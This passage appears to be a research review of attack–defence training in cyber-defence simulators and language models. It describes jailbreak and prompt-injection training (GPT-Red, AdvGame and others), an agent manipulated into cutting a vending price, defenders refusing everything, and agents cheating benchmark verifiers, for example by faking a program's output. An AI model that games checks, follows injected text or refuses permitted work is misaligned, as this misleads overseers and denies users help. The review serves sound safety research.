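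The defender recovered without retraining because its collection already contained policies that could handle the new attack, and solving the enlarged table gave them more weight. A curriculum that kept only the latest defender would have had to train this defence again.

Palmer and colleagues also tested whether the defender could improve. The best new full-length defender lost 27.8 points, with a standard error of 1.5, compared with 29.6 for the final mixture. So neither side could gain much by training a new policy, as expected at an equilibrium. But Palmer and colleagues ran most full-length settings only once, and one unusual attacker had already overturned this conclusion.

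The rounds also produced some of the clearest evidence of a brittle shortcut. The original Cybermonic defender lost 117.8 points per episode to the attacker from the second step, while the final mixture lost 22.0 to the same attacker. Every policy in the mixture used the same kind of network and learning algorithm as the original, so the difference came from the opponents they had trained against. The attacker had trapped the original defender in a loop, retaking one company server each time the defender restored it. It had full control of that server on about 60% of turns, but against the mixture it was mostly confined to the staff computers. Some of the 117.8 points were penalties for the defender's own restores, and the mixture had an advantage because it had encountered this attacker before.

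### What a negative exploitability means

In *AI vs. AI*, a conference poster about the same framework, Miles (2024) reports that the defender's exploitability in CAGE 2 fell from 39.52 to −12.50, a "132% reduction". Exploitability here is the extra reward the attacker gets by switching from its current policies to the best response that training can find.

True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current policy and do no worse. A result of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did 12.50 points worse than the existing ones. The poster describes this as the desired outcome, but failed attacker training would produce the same result, so it can't establish that the defender has no weakness left. In PrimAITE, another simulator, with a genetic algorithm as the attacker, exploitability fell by 81% but stayed positive.

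Palmer and colleagues' experiment in CAGE 4 shows how hard this is to judge. The original defenders lost 448 points to the first trained attacker and up to 492 to the next ones. The equilibrium loss was 409 after one response from each side, 413 after five steps and 412 at the end, and attackers trained for longer couldn't match the existing mixture. Almost all the improvement came from the first retrained defenders, which blocked traffic into the most valuable parts of the network much more often. That again points to a gap in the original defenders' training rather than a bad reward.

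The game may have settled that quickly because blocking traffic is a very good defence, or because the attackers were weak. Masukawa and colleagues later drove a closely related graph-network defender's score down to −2,084, a loss about four times as large as any that Palmer and colleagues' attackers inflicted on the original. The two experiments had different set-ups, and Masukawa and colleagues didn't test the retrained defenders. Still, a gap that large makes it hard to be confident that the CAGE 4 rounds had come close to a true equilibrium.

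Strong attackers are harder to train when they have more actions to choose from. In *CyGym* (2025), another simulator for double-oracle experiments, a player can act on any subset of the machines in a single turn, and thirteen machines would have 8,192 subsets. CyGym's method learns to estimate the value of an action, then changes the action one part at a time, keeping several promising candidates. This makes the search manageable but doesn't guarantee finding the best response.

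### When both sides learn together

Other researchers train the attacker and defender together. In 2022, Kunz and colleagues extended CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator built for training attackers, so that it could train defenders too. According to *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, their defenders adapted and greatly reduced the attacker's progress. Makarem and colleagues did something similar in 2026 on attack graphs, which map how control of one machine can lead to control of another.

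Joint training exposes the defender to a changing opponent, which should make it harder for the defender to memorise one attack pattern. But low attacker progress can mean that the defender became strong or that the attacker never learned much, as in Shahid and colleagues' server simulation. Neither result is enough to identify a brittle shortcut or reward hacking. That would require freezing the defender and testing it against an attacker from outside the training run.

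### Dense and sparse rewards

All of these defenders except those in CyberWheel learned from long lists of penalties. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared such dense rewards, which give feedback on almost every turn, with sparse rewards, which depend on only one or two outcomes. All its attackers followed fixed scripts, so it did not include attack–defence training rounds.

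To compare defenders trained on different rewards, researchers used a measure independent of those rewards. They counted compromised machines during a turn and at its end, and took the larger number. A standard score can miss a machine that the attacker compromises and the defender cleans within the same turn.

The table shows the average count per turn, so lower is better. Yawning Titan is a simpler simulator, which Bates and colleagues set up as a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The last column averages the worst 5% of results in MiniCAGE.

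| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 for a good state | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: +1 for a good state, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse: −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense: the usual list of penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, a good state was one with no compromised machines, and the worst outcome was losing all of them. In MiniCAGE, the good state also required the attacker to be confined to the staff section, and the worst outcome was disruption of the critical server. Rewarding the good state worked well because every episode starts in or near it, so the defender earns rewards from the beginning. Penalising only the worst outcome worked badly because that outcome becomes rare as the defender improves, leaving it little to learn from.

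Sparse rewards had a large advantage in Yawning Titan. On the 50-machine chain, when the attacker always moved first, both rewards that included the +1 led to the best possible policy in all 25 training runs, while the dense rewards never did. When the order of moves was random, defenders did much worse with every reward, even though they had trained under those conditions. This suggests that the task had become harder, and it isn't evidence that the defenders had learned a brittle shortcut.

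In MiniCAGE, the defenders trained with sparse rewards had slightly better averages, but the defender trained with dense rewards did clearly better in the worst 5% of results. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk policies. Their Yawning Titan results support this, but whether it holds for MiniCAGE depends on which risk matters most.

The defenders' behaviour explains part of the difference. Against the defender trained with the sparse +1 reward, the attacker gained full control of a machine in the company section 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times against the defender trained with the dense reward. In the operations section, the figures were 0.3 and 8.1. The sparse defender also restored machines less often, although its reward did not penalise restoring. But the attacker disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per episode against the sparse defender,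 compared with 0.03 times against the dense one.

This result comes closer to reward hacking than any other in these studies. The defender trained with the dense reward learned to tolerate a lot of intrusion while protecting the server that carried the heavy penalty. That is a failure if the aim is to keep intruders out of the network. If the aim is to keep the critical server running, it is what the designers wanted, and the defender trained with the sparse reward did worse. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective, which can't be determined from the simulation.

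The choice of reward also matters because attacker and defender start in opposite positions. The defender begins with a healthy network and can learn from a simple reward for keeping it that way. The attacker begins far from the critical server, so it would learn almost nothing from a simple reward for reaching the server. Giving the attacker its own reward for each stage of the attack solves this problem, but the game is then no longer zero-sum, and the attacker may collect these rewards without finding the most damaging attack. Palmer and colleagues' form of reward shaping gives more frequent feedback without changing the underlying game, but in their experiments it did little for the attacker, which needed the help more than the defender did.

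## What have they revealed in language models?

An attack on a language model can be any text, whereas the attacker in a network simulator chooses from a fixed list of moves. The researcher places the text in a simulated conversation, or in something the model reads while it works, such as an email. A program or another model then checks the response to determine whether the attack succeeded. The defender also has ordinary tasks to complete, and resisting attacks is of little use if it stops doing those tasks.

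### Scoring an attack made of text

A jailbreak is a request worded to get help that the model's developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text meant to make the model disobey its developer or user. It can come from the person typing or from a tool result, which is what the model gets back when it runs a search, opens a file or calls another program.

Some attacks have an outcome that a program can check. If the developer has told the model to keep a number secret, the program can look for that number in the reply. Harmfulness is harder to define, so researchers usually have a judge, a second language model, read the exchange and return a label or a score. Judges make mistakes, and a trained attacker may learn to fool the judge instead of the defender.

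Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained attackers succeeded on the first attempt for 58% to 81% of the test requests, and within eight attempts for all of them.

### The refuse-everything shortcut

Just as Bagunu's defender could have aborted every key exchange, a language model that trains only on harmful requests can earn full reward by refusing them all. AdvGRPO, the method that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, therefore mixes in harmless requests and uses two scores between 0 and 1. On a harmful request the defender earns 1 − A, where A is how fully its answer meets the attacker's goal. On a harmless request it earns H, a score for helpfulness. If a share α of the requests is harmful, a defender that refuses everything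 averages

α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α.

With equal numbers of each kind, that is 0.5, while a defender that can tell them apart can approach 1.

Training needs to include the harmless requests from the start. AdvGRPO's learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once a defender refuses a harmless request every time, all its responses score the same, so it can't learn from comparing them.

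Even if training includes plainly harmless requests, a defender may still learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Self-RedTeam, the method Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, therefore has the attacker rewrite harmless requests to look dangerous. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker earns a reward if the defender refuses the rewritten versions.

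Attack–defence training can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In one variant of Self-RedTeam, neither the attacker nor the defender could reason privately before writing. Disguised harmful requests succeeded against this defender only 6.2% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the main version, but it answered just 47.0% of the harmless requests that looked harmful. The main version answered 80.6% of these, and the model before training answered 99.2%. The variant still answered 92.4% of simpler harmless requests, so a test using only those would have missed most of the unnecessary refusals.

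A defender can also lose skills unrelated to refusing. The main version's score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.8% to 59.2%, even though Liu and colleagues had added ordinary chat examples to its training to preserve conversational quality.

### Self-RedTeam, AdvGRPO and AdvGame

Self-RedTeam, AdvGRPO and AdvGame (Paulus et al.) all train an attacker and a defender on single exchanges, but they connect the two in different ways.

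| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGRPO | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One model plays both roles | Two models | Two models |
| Updates | Both roles in the same update | Sides alternate every ten steps | Both models at every step |
| Attacker's main goal | Make the defender lose | Get a harmful answer | Get the defender to mistake one kind of request for the other |
| Source of the reward | Labels from a classifier | A judge's scores | A judge's choice between two responses |

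Suppose the defender in Self-RedTeam gets a positive reward for a safe and useful response, zero for a refusal and a negative reward for an unsafe response. Because the main rewards are zero-sum, Liu and colleagues can prove that the defender's reward at equilibrium is at least zero on every prompt. The defender can always get zero by refusing, and at equilibrium the attacker can't lower the defender's reward by switching to another prompt.

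The guarantee covers safety only as the reward model measures it, and it applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be hard in practice. A defender that refuses everything also scores zero on every prompt, so the guarantee does not rule out that shortcut.

Paulus and colleagues object to both the zero-sum reward and the shared model. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a proper refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting a useful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. They also argue that sharing weights mixes up the two roles and may lead the attacker to refuse to attack. Liu and colleagues found that their attacker sometimes did refuse. They regard this as a safety benefit because it makes the finished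 model less likely to write attacks for someone else, but the refusals also give the defender weaker practice.

The groups disagree about whether GRPO is stable enough for this kind of training. When Paulus and colleagues tried it in AdvGame, rewards fluctuated heavily and the attack success rate on HarmBench was 14.9%, compared with 4.7% for their preferred method, which learns from the judge's choices between pairs of responses. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, every run of AdvGRPO stayed stable, even when they removed one of three parts (the attacker's head start, the longer alternating phases or the separate scaling of each reward). GRPO can therefore work, but it is unclear from these experiments why it failed in AdvGame. Paulus and colleagues accept that better tuning or a better reward might have fixed it.

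The next table shows percentages before and after training with the same seven-billion-parameter defender, Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows show attack success rates on standard test sets, and the last shows how often the defender answered harmless prompts that look harmful. The AdvGRPO column is for its larger attacker.

| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 → 16.8 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 18.8 → 4.7 |
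| WildJailbreak | 69.6 → 41.1 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 85.9 → 21.2 |
| DAN | 36.3 → 36.3 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 39.3 → 24.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 → 22.0 | 38.6 → 1.2 | 23.7 → 1.7 |
| Harmless lookalikes answered | 100 → 98.4 | 100 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 88.8 |

The starting figures differ for the same model because the groups used different judges, so the proportional fall is more informative than the final number. By that measure, AdvGame did best on all four attack tests. It had an advantage on WildJailbreak because its training requests came from the same collection, while AdvGRPO's harmful requests came from elsewhere. AdvGame did less well with a defender based on Llama 3.1, which answered only 69.9% of the harmless lookalikes, down from 98.8%.

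All the attacks in this table existed before the defenders finished training. Paulus and colleagues also ran three attack programs that search for a prompt effective against the specific model being attacked. The success rates of the two that write readable text fell from 45.0% and 48.8% on the original Qwen model to 7.2% and 10.0% on the AdvGame defender. The third uses access to the model's internals to search for unreadable strings. Its success rate fell from 61.6% on the original model to 25.3% against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam was therefore limited to the readable attacks it had trained on.

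### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run the largest published experiment of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It was built mainly to find prompt injections against agents, models that carry out tasks with tools.

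Wallace and colleagues turned OpenAI's existing training tasks into attack exercises. A step of training goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one defender from a varied population.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees the response and revises the draft. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
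4. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, which earn no reward.
5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

The validity checks keep the exercise realistic by preventing the attacker from winning through changes to parts of the simulation that no outsider could reach. The attacker can usually alter only a single tool result or a few unprotected files. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject requests to translate harmful material that the attacker has supplied, because the translation would give the attacker no new information.

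Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in a smaller experiment with one attacker and one smaller GPT-5 model. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to stop the current kind of attack, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks appeared only later.

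Dips like these could also come from a defender that keeps forgetting and relearning, as in Hill's board game. Steady progress is the more likely explanation here, because later attackers were better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender, and the defender's resistance to attacks from outside the experiment rose fairly steadily. Defenders trained against frozen attackers, including one that could test and revise its attacks, improved more slowly and ended up less robust.

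With only one defender to beat, however, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that a population of defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness. To test this, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it had found for one model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent rather than rely on one attack that worked on every model.

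After training, GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people attacked AI agents. GPT-Red succeeded in far more of these scenarios than the human competitors had, though Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses. GPT-Red also developed attacks in a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

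### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded. After Wallace and colleagues corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition.

GPT-5.6 resisted a smaller share of attacks in harder tests. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each broad type of task, and all the tasks in which an agent writes code. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the category. This is a harsher measure than the 4%, because Wallace and colleagues had selected many of these attacks for their strength. Some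 grading errors also make a perfect score impossible.

The largest gain was against direct prompt injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker, but the two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red's attacks may not account for the whole improvement. The smaller experiment, which changed only the attacker, is better evidence that trained attackers help.

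The 4% figure, like some of the reassuring results in Go, comes from an attacker that had not trained against the finished defender. KataGo's repairs stopped one attacker almost entirely, but a newly trained attacker then won more than half of its games. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could still test and revise each attack against the finished GPT-5.6, which makes this a stronger test than replaying old attacks. An attacker that continued training against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better, and Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to help train stronger attackers.

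### Attackers that lose variety

The collapse that Wallace and colleagues saw with a single defender also happened in AdvGRPO, where Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request. They tried two remedies meant to keep its word choice more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other left the dominant strategy unchanged, probably because an attacker can vary its wording a lot without changing its strategy.

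Two studies from November 2026 measured the loss of variety in attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* followed three runs of twelve rounds, in which the attacker was rewarded only for success. After each update to the attacker, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 test requests. A separate model converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The study measured variety as the average distance between attacks on the same request, scaled so that an untrained attacker scores 1.

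Variety rose at first in two of the three runs, then fell in all of them, ending between 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%. Over the same period, the attackers' first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from almost nothing to between 58% and 85%. In the last few updates, 63% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, which none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes had done. The runs didn't all narrow in the same way, as one ended with 79% of its successes in this category and another spread them across four categories.

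Longer attacks tend to score as more alike on this measure, and the attacks grew longer in every run. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the loss to between 28% and 32%. The study used only one model to measure similarity, and nobody checked the categories by hand. The decision to stop after twelve rounds was based partly on interim results, which makes the statistical intervals look more certain than they are.

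These runs had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether the changing defender caused the narrowing. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared the same training method with two variations, one in which the defender stayed frozen and one in which the attacker learned at half the usual rate.

| Setting | Variety after 12 attacker updates | Variety after 24 |
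|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Both learn, attacker at half rate | 0.995 | 0.71 |

The attacker's attacks narrowed sooner against a frozen defender, so updating the defender seems to delay the loss of variety without preventing it. Tava identifies the reward as the likely cause. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's attacks as a whole after every update, including the first. Attacks that resembled an earlier success were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than others. Rewarding only success therefore pushes the attacker towards a cluster of similar attacks, and nothing in the reward counteracts this. By the end of the run in which both sides learned, more than 80% of the attacker's training attacks began with the same four words.

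This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Tava didn't change the reward to see whether variety recovered. Each setting had only one run, and chance differences between runs were large early on. The normal and frozen-defender runs had identical settings for their first two updates, but their variety scores differed by 0.16 in that period. The defender's updates were very small, so a defender that learned more between attacker updates might have had a different effect.

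Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. In Self-RedTeam, the variety of attacks fell when the attacker trained against a fixed defender but rose when both roles learned together. Their attacker could reason privately before writing, and the version without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks. The attacker was also rewarded for things other than success, such as preserving the meaning of the original request. The two groups agree that a fixed defender leads to narrow attacks. The attacker's other rewards and how it plans its attacks may determine whether a learning defender prevents the narrowing or only delays it.

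### How a narrow attacker hides weaknesses

When the attacker loses variety, the defender's score can level off while serious weaknesses remain. Suppose there are two kinds of attack. The first used to work well, so the attacker came to rely on it, and the defender has since learned to stop it 98% of the time. The second would succeed 60% of the time, but the attacker now uses it only once in a thousand attempts. The overall attack success rate is

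0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.60 ≈ 2%.

The defender appears to have nothing left to learn. Its training contains almost no examples of the second attack, so it has little chance to improve against that attack.

The attacker could recover by learning that the second kind of attack works better, but it would have few chances to learn this. In the two November studies, the attacker wrote 1,536 attacks before each update, 16 for each of 96 requests. If one in a thousand were of the second kind, there would be only one or two per update, and those might fail. More rounds would then keep producing the same score. A cross-round table could also miss the weakness if all the saved attackers had narrowed in the same way.

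The November studies didn't produce such a plateau, because their attackers kept succeeding. AdvGRPO came closer in one run with the larger attacker, where both sides' rewards settled after about 500 steps. A defender trained against that attacker let through 4.7% of HarmBench attacks but 24.0% of DAN attacks, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe as unlike those in its training. They suggest that the attacker's lack of variety may explain the difference.

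Measuring the variety of attacks during training would at least give a warning. If variety falls while the defender's score levels off, the attacker may have stopped exploring. Testing the defender against attacks from other sources can then show whether its score overstates its strength. Bullwinkel and colleagues also propose rewarding the attacker for new strategies and training it against several defenders, as OpenAI did.

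### Revising the guardrail instead of the model

The rounds can also improve a defence without changing any model's weights. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used them to revise a guardrail, a filter that checks each prompt against written rules before the main model answers. In each round, an attacking system made up to 30 attempts per request to get past the current guardrail and obtain a harmful answer. A language model then added more general rules based on the attacks that had succeeded. Huang and colleagues tested each new set of rules on harmless prompts too, so that the guardrail couldn't succeed by blocking everything.

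Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests that the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%. The average number of attempts a successful attack needed rose from 1.5 to about 11. Each round's figures were measured on new attacks, before the guardrail was revised in response to them. The attacking system started afresh each round and its models never learned, so a weakening attacker is unlikely to explain the improvement.

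The cross-round results showed no forgetting, as each later guardrail did better against the attacks from every round, including the oldest. One likely reason is that adding a rule leaves the earlier rules in place, whereas training a neural network changes weights that its old defences depend on. The guardrail blocked few harmless prompts, but a language model wrote the test prompts, and they may have been easier than real ones.

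The final guardrail still failed on 55% of harmful requests, and four rounds are too few to show where improvement would stop. Huang and colleagues also tested it on attacks from other collections, where its success rate reached 100% on one set and 99% on another. The first guardrail had already stopped 96% of the attacks in the second set, so that result is only weak evidence that the new rules generalise.

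In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues applied the rounds to a pharmacy management program with ten known security flaws. One agent attacked the program and another repaired its code. After five rounds, the repairs stopped 90% of the attacks and the program still worked. A comparison system that made repairs without reports from an attacker broke the service in up to 60% of cases. These repairs resemble a model that refuses every request, because an attack can't succeed against a service that has stopped running. A score that counted only failed attacks would have treated them as successes, but Huang and colleagues also tested whether the program still did its job.

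## Is the fault in the policy, the reward or the simulator?

If the attacker earns exactly what the defender loses, the rounds can't expose harm that their shared reward leaves out, because the attacker isn't rewarded for causing that harm and the defender isn't penalised for allowing or causing it.

### A perfect score with every service down

Suppose a network has ten machines, and the defender loses 1 point per turn for each machine the attacker controls. The defender can disconnect a machine to put it out of the attacker's reach. A defender that disconnects all ten at the start scores 0, the best possible score, even though nobody can then use the machines. The attacker also scores 0, whatever it tries.

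Another defender keeps all ten machines running, but the attacker controls one of them for five turns, so this defender scores −5. Training therefore favours the defender that shut everything down. The ranking reverses if the score counts every turn a machine was offline or under the attacker's control. The first defender then loses 1,000 machine-turns and the second loses 5.

More rounds won't correct this. A newly trained attacker also scores 0, as does every saved attacker in the cross-round table. The defender's exploitability is 0 because no opponent can lower its score, much as no prompt can get a harmful answer from a language model that refuses every request. The defender has found an equilibrium of the game as written.

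*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) tested a defender similar to this one. In its zero-sum game, the defender watches for alerts and decides when to take the next of seven defensive actions, the last of which blocks all incoming traffic. One of the comparison defenders took an action whenever it saw any alert. Intrusions against it lasted almost no time, compared with an average of two time steps against the learned defender and three against one based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detector. It was the best defender by that measure alone, but it blocked more of the legitimate clients' traffic than any other. The game's reward included a penalty for acting when no intrusion was under way, so training discouraged this behaviour.

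A zero-sum attacker misses only harm that the reward omits. It will still find anything harmless that the reward penalises, such as unnecessary restores in CAGE 4.

### Measuring the harm and paying for it

One fix is to record an outcome outside the reward, such as the share of users' requests that succeed. In the ten-machine network that share would be zero, which would reveal the problem immediately, without changing the training.

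In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 25 specialists. They advise researchers to record how often the attacker hits each machine, what kind of attack it uses and where the defender acts. This information has to come from the simulator's own state, which some benchmarks make hard to obtain. Rice and colleagues report that the CAGE 4 evaluation script saves neither the reward for each turn nor the true state of the network, and that the function meant to break the reward down by machine fails with an error. They therefore had to build their own recorder.

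Another fix is to reward the attacker for the real harm. In the ten-machine network, the attacker could earn one point per turn for each machine that is offline or under its control. Against the defender that disconnected everything, it would score 1,000 while the defender still scored a perfect 0. That mismatch would show that at least one of the scores is a poor measure of security. Changing the attacker's reward has already exposed a similar gap in CAGE 2, where an attacker rewarded for progress towards the critical server disrupted it far more often than one trained on the simulator's own penalties.

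Changing the attacker's reward doesn't give the defender a reason to stay connected, so the designers have to change its reward too. Suppose they charge c points per turn for each disconnected machine. Disconnecting all ten then costs 10c per turn, while leaving them connected costs m, the average number of machines the attacker would hold. Shutting everything down is still the cheaper of the two whenever

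10c < m.

With c = 0.5, the shutdown loses the defender 5 points per turn. That penalty is worth taking if the attacker would otherwise hold eight machines, but not if it would hold one. A penalty that works in the first round may therefore be too low once the attacker has improved, so it makes sense to keep recording the outside measure in every round.

### Attackers that hack their own reward

An attacker with its own reward can hack that reward, which gives the defender poor practice. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* measured how much this can matter. Its attacker writes requests to accompany images, and its defender learns to refuse the harmful ones. The attacker's reward is 1 if a separate safety model judges the defender's response unsafe and the request follows the required format, and 0 otherwise. Like the language-model attackers that lost variety, it gets no extra reward for trying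 something new.

The full method stops training if the variety of the attacker's requests falls by 10%, or if the defender refuses 5% of harmless requests in a validation set. The table shows what happened without each of these two checks. The middle columns give attack success rates on two standard test sets, and the last column shows how often the defender refused ordinary exam-style questions.

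| Defender | JailBreakV-28k | MM-SafetyBench | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.2% | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| One round, both checks | 2.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Three rounds, both checks | 0.6% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| No check on the attacker | 9.1% | 37.4% | 10.3% |
| No check on the defender | 0.6% | 3.2% | 13.3% |

Without the check on the attacker, the full procedure produced a much weaker defender than a single round with both checks. The attacker earned high rewards throughout, so anyone judging by its reward curve would have thought training was going well. But the check also limits how long training runs, so some of the defender's weakness may have come from overtraining rather than repetitive attacks.

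Anyone who measured only attack success would have thought the result without the check on the defender was almost perfect. The defender's reward depends on whether its response contains a common refusal phrase when the request should be refused. This is easy to compute, but a defender could in principle earn the reward by apologising and then answering the harmful request. Judging the whole response separately would catch this.

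Partial credit creates similar problems for attackers in computer networks. An attacker that earns a small bonus for every valid command can scan the same machine over and over without trying to break in. A bonus for stealing a password may lead it to steal one and stop. The average reward can also fall as the attacker improves, because break-in attempts fail more often than scans. How far the attacker gets into the network is a better guide to its progress.

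### Faults in the simulator

Both sides can also exploit actions that the simulator shouldn't allow. The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, from the 2019 paper *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. In an arena with movable boxes and ramps, hiders earned points for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let them move a box while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before the seekers could reach them.

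The reward measured what the designers wanted, but the simulator's physics was wrong. Further rounds didn't remove the fault, and they taught the hiders to defend against a move that would be impossible in the real world. A network defender could likewise waste its training on attacks that only work in the simulator.

Errors in network simulators are harder to see than the one that let agents surf on boxes. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that in CAGE 2 only some types of break-in reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. The defender's observations also missed some break-ins, and the simulator confused one type of decoy with another. An attacker rewarded according to that penalty would learn to avoid any break-in that the simulator failed to count, however useful in reality.

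The organisers of CAGE 2 fixed two other errors in August 2022, a month after the competition's deadline. One had made a type of break-in fail on two of the staff computers. The other had made the defender start each episode with false information that the attacker had already scanned every machine. The winning entry got its best scores on the uncorrected version, so *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) retrained it before using it as a baseline.

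In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues found an error that changes a defender's score without changing anything it does to the network. A restore takes five turns. If the defender gives a busy agent an order, the simulator discards it without an error message, but still deducts a point if the order was a restore. The documented observation doesn't show which agents are busy, so both standard reference defenders check for this in their own code. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in one of them, its score fell by 146 points per episode, more than doubling its losses, even though the simulator carried out exactly the same actions as before.

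This error also led Rice and colleagues to a wrong conclusion about the defenders. They had added a supervising rule that could see the true state of the network and ordered the agents to restore compromised machines. Against an attacker focused on disruption, the rule recovered 49% of the extra losses for one reference defender but only 14% for the other, so they concluded that the second defender's design made it harder to direct. When they made the rule wait until each agent was free, it recovered 59% and 67%. The second defender's agents had been busy more often, so the simulator had discarded more of the rule's orders.

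Hicks and colleagues warn about faults in how a simulator presents the task, as well as in the simulated network itself. For example, "magic" observations give the defender information that no real monitoring tool could provide, such as a flag showing whether a machine is compromised. A defender trained in a simulator without ordinary users can learn to block normal traffic. Many simulators also make the attacker and defender take turns, so they recommend testing whether a trained policy depends on that order. They advise designers to compare observations and the effects of actions in the simulator with those of real software.

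They also recommend training attackers and defenders against each other where possible, which means two learning programs are searching for errors in the simulator. Checks against real software become more important as the rounds continue.

### Turning the rounds on the scoring

The rounds can also improve the program that awards the points, rather than the defender. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, applied them to verifiers, the programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a benchmark task. They asked three leading language models to pass 1,968 tasks without doing the work. On 323 of the tasks (16%), at least one model succeeded. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes, and an agent could cheat by replacing the program that reports the sizes with a script that always printed the expected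 answer.

The hacker–fixer loop uses three language models: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without solving the task. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the verifier to block that method. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The loop runs for up to ten iterations, or until the hacker fails three times in a row.

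The solver has the same purpose as ordinary episodes in a defender's training. Without it, a fixer could stop all cheating by rejecting every answer, just as the defender in the ten-machine network stopped all intrusions by disconnecting every machine. In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues checked each change against a single known solution instead of using a solver, to save computing power. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, and the check didn't detect this because the known solution didn't compile code that way.

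That experiment used KernelBench, a set of tasks in which agents write fast code for graphics processors. Attacks based on publicly reported exploits succeeded 62% of the time against the original verifier and never against the repaired one. On Terminal Bench, which covers a wider range of command-line tasks, the success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The KernelBench tasks all use the same verifier, so a repair found on one task protects the others. This probably explains much of the difference.

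Zhong and colleagues also tested the repaired verifiers with a stronger model that was not used in the loop and received no hints. Its success rate fell from 76% to zero on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench. The weaker hacker in the loop could read the verifier's code, which helped make up for the difference in ability.

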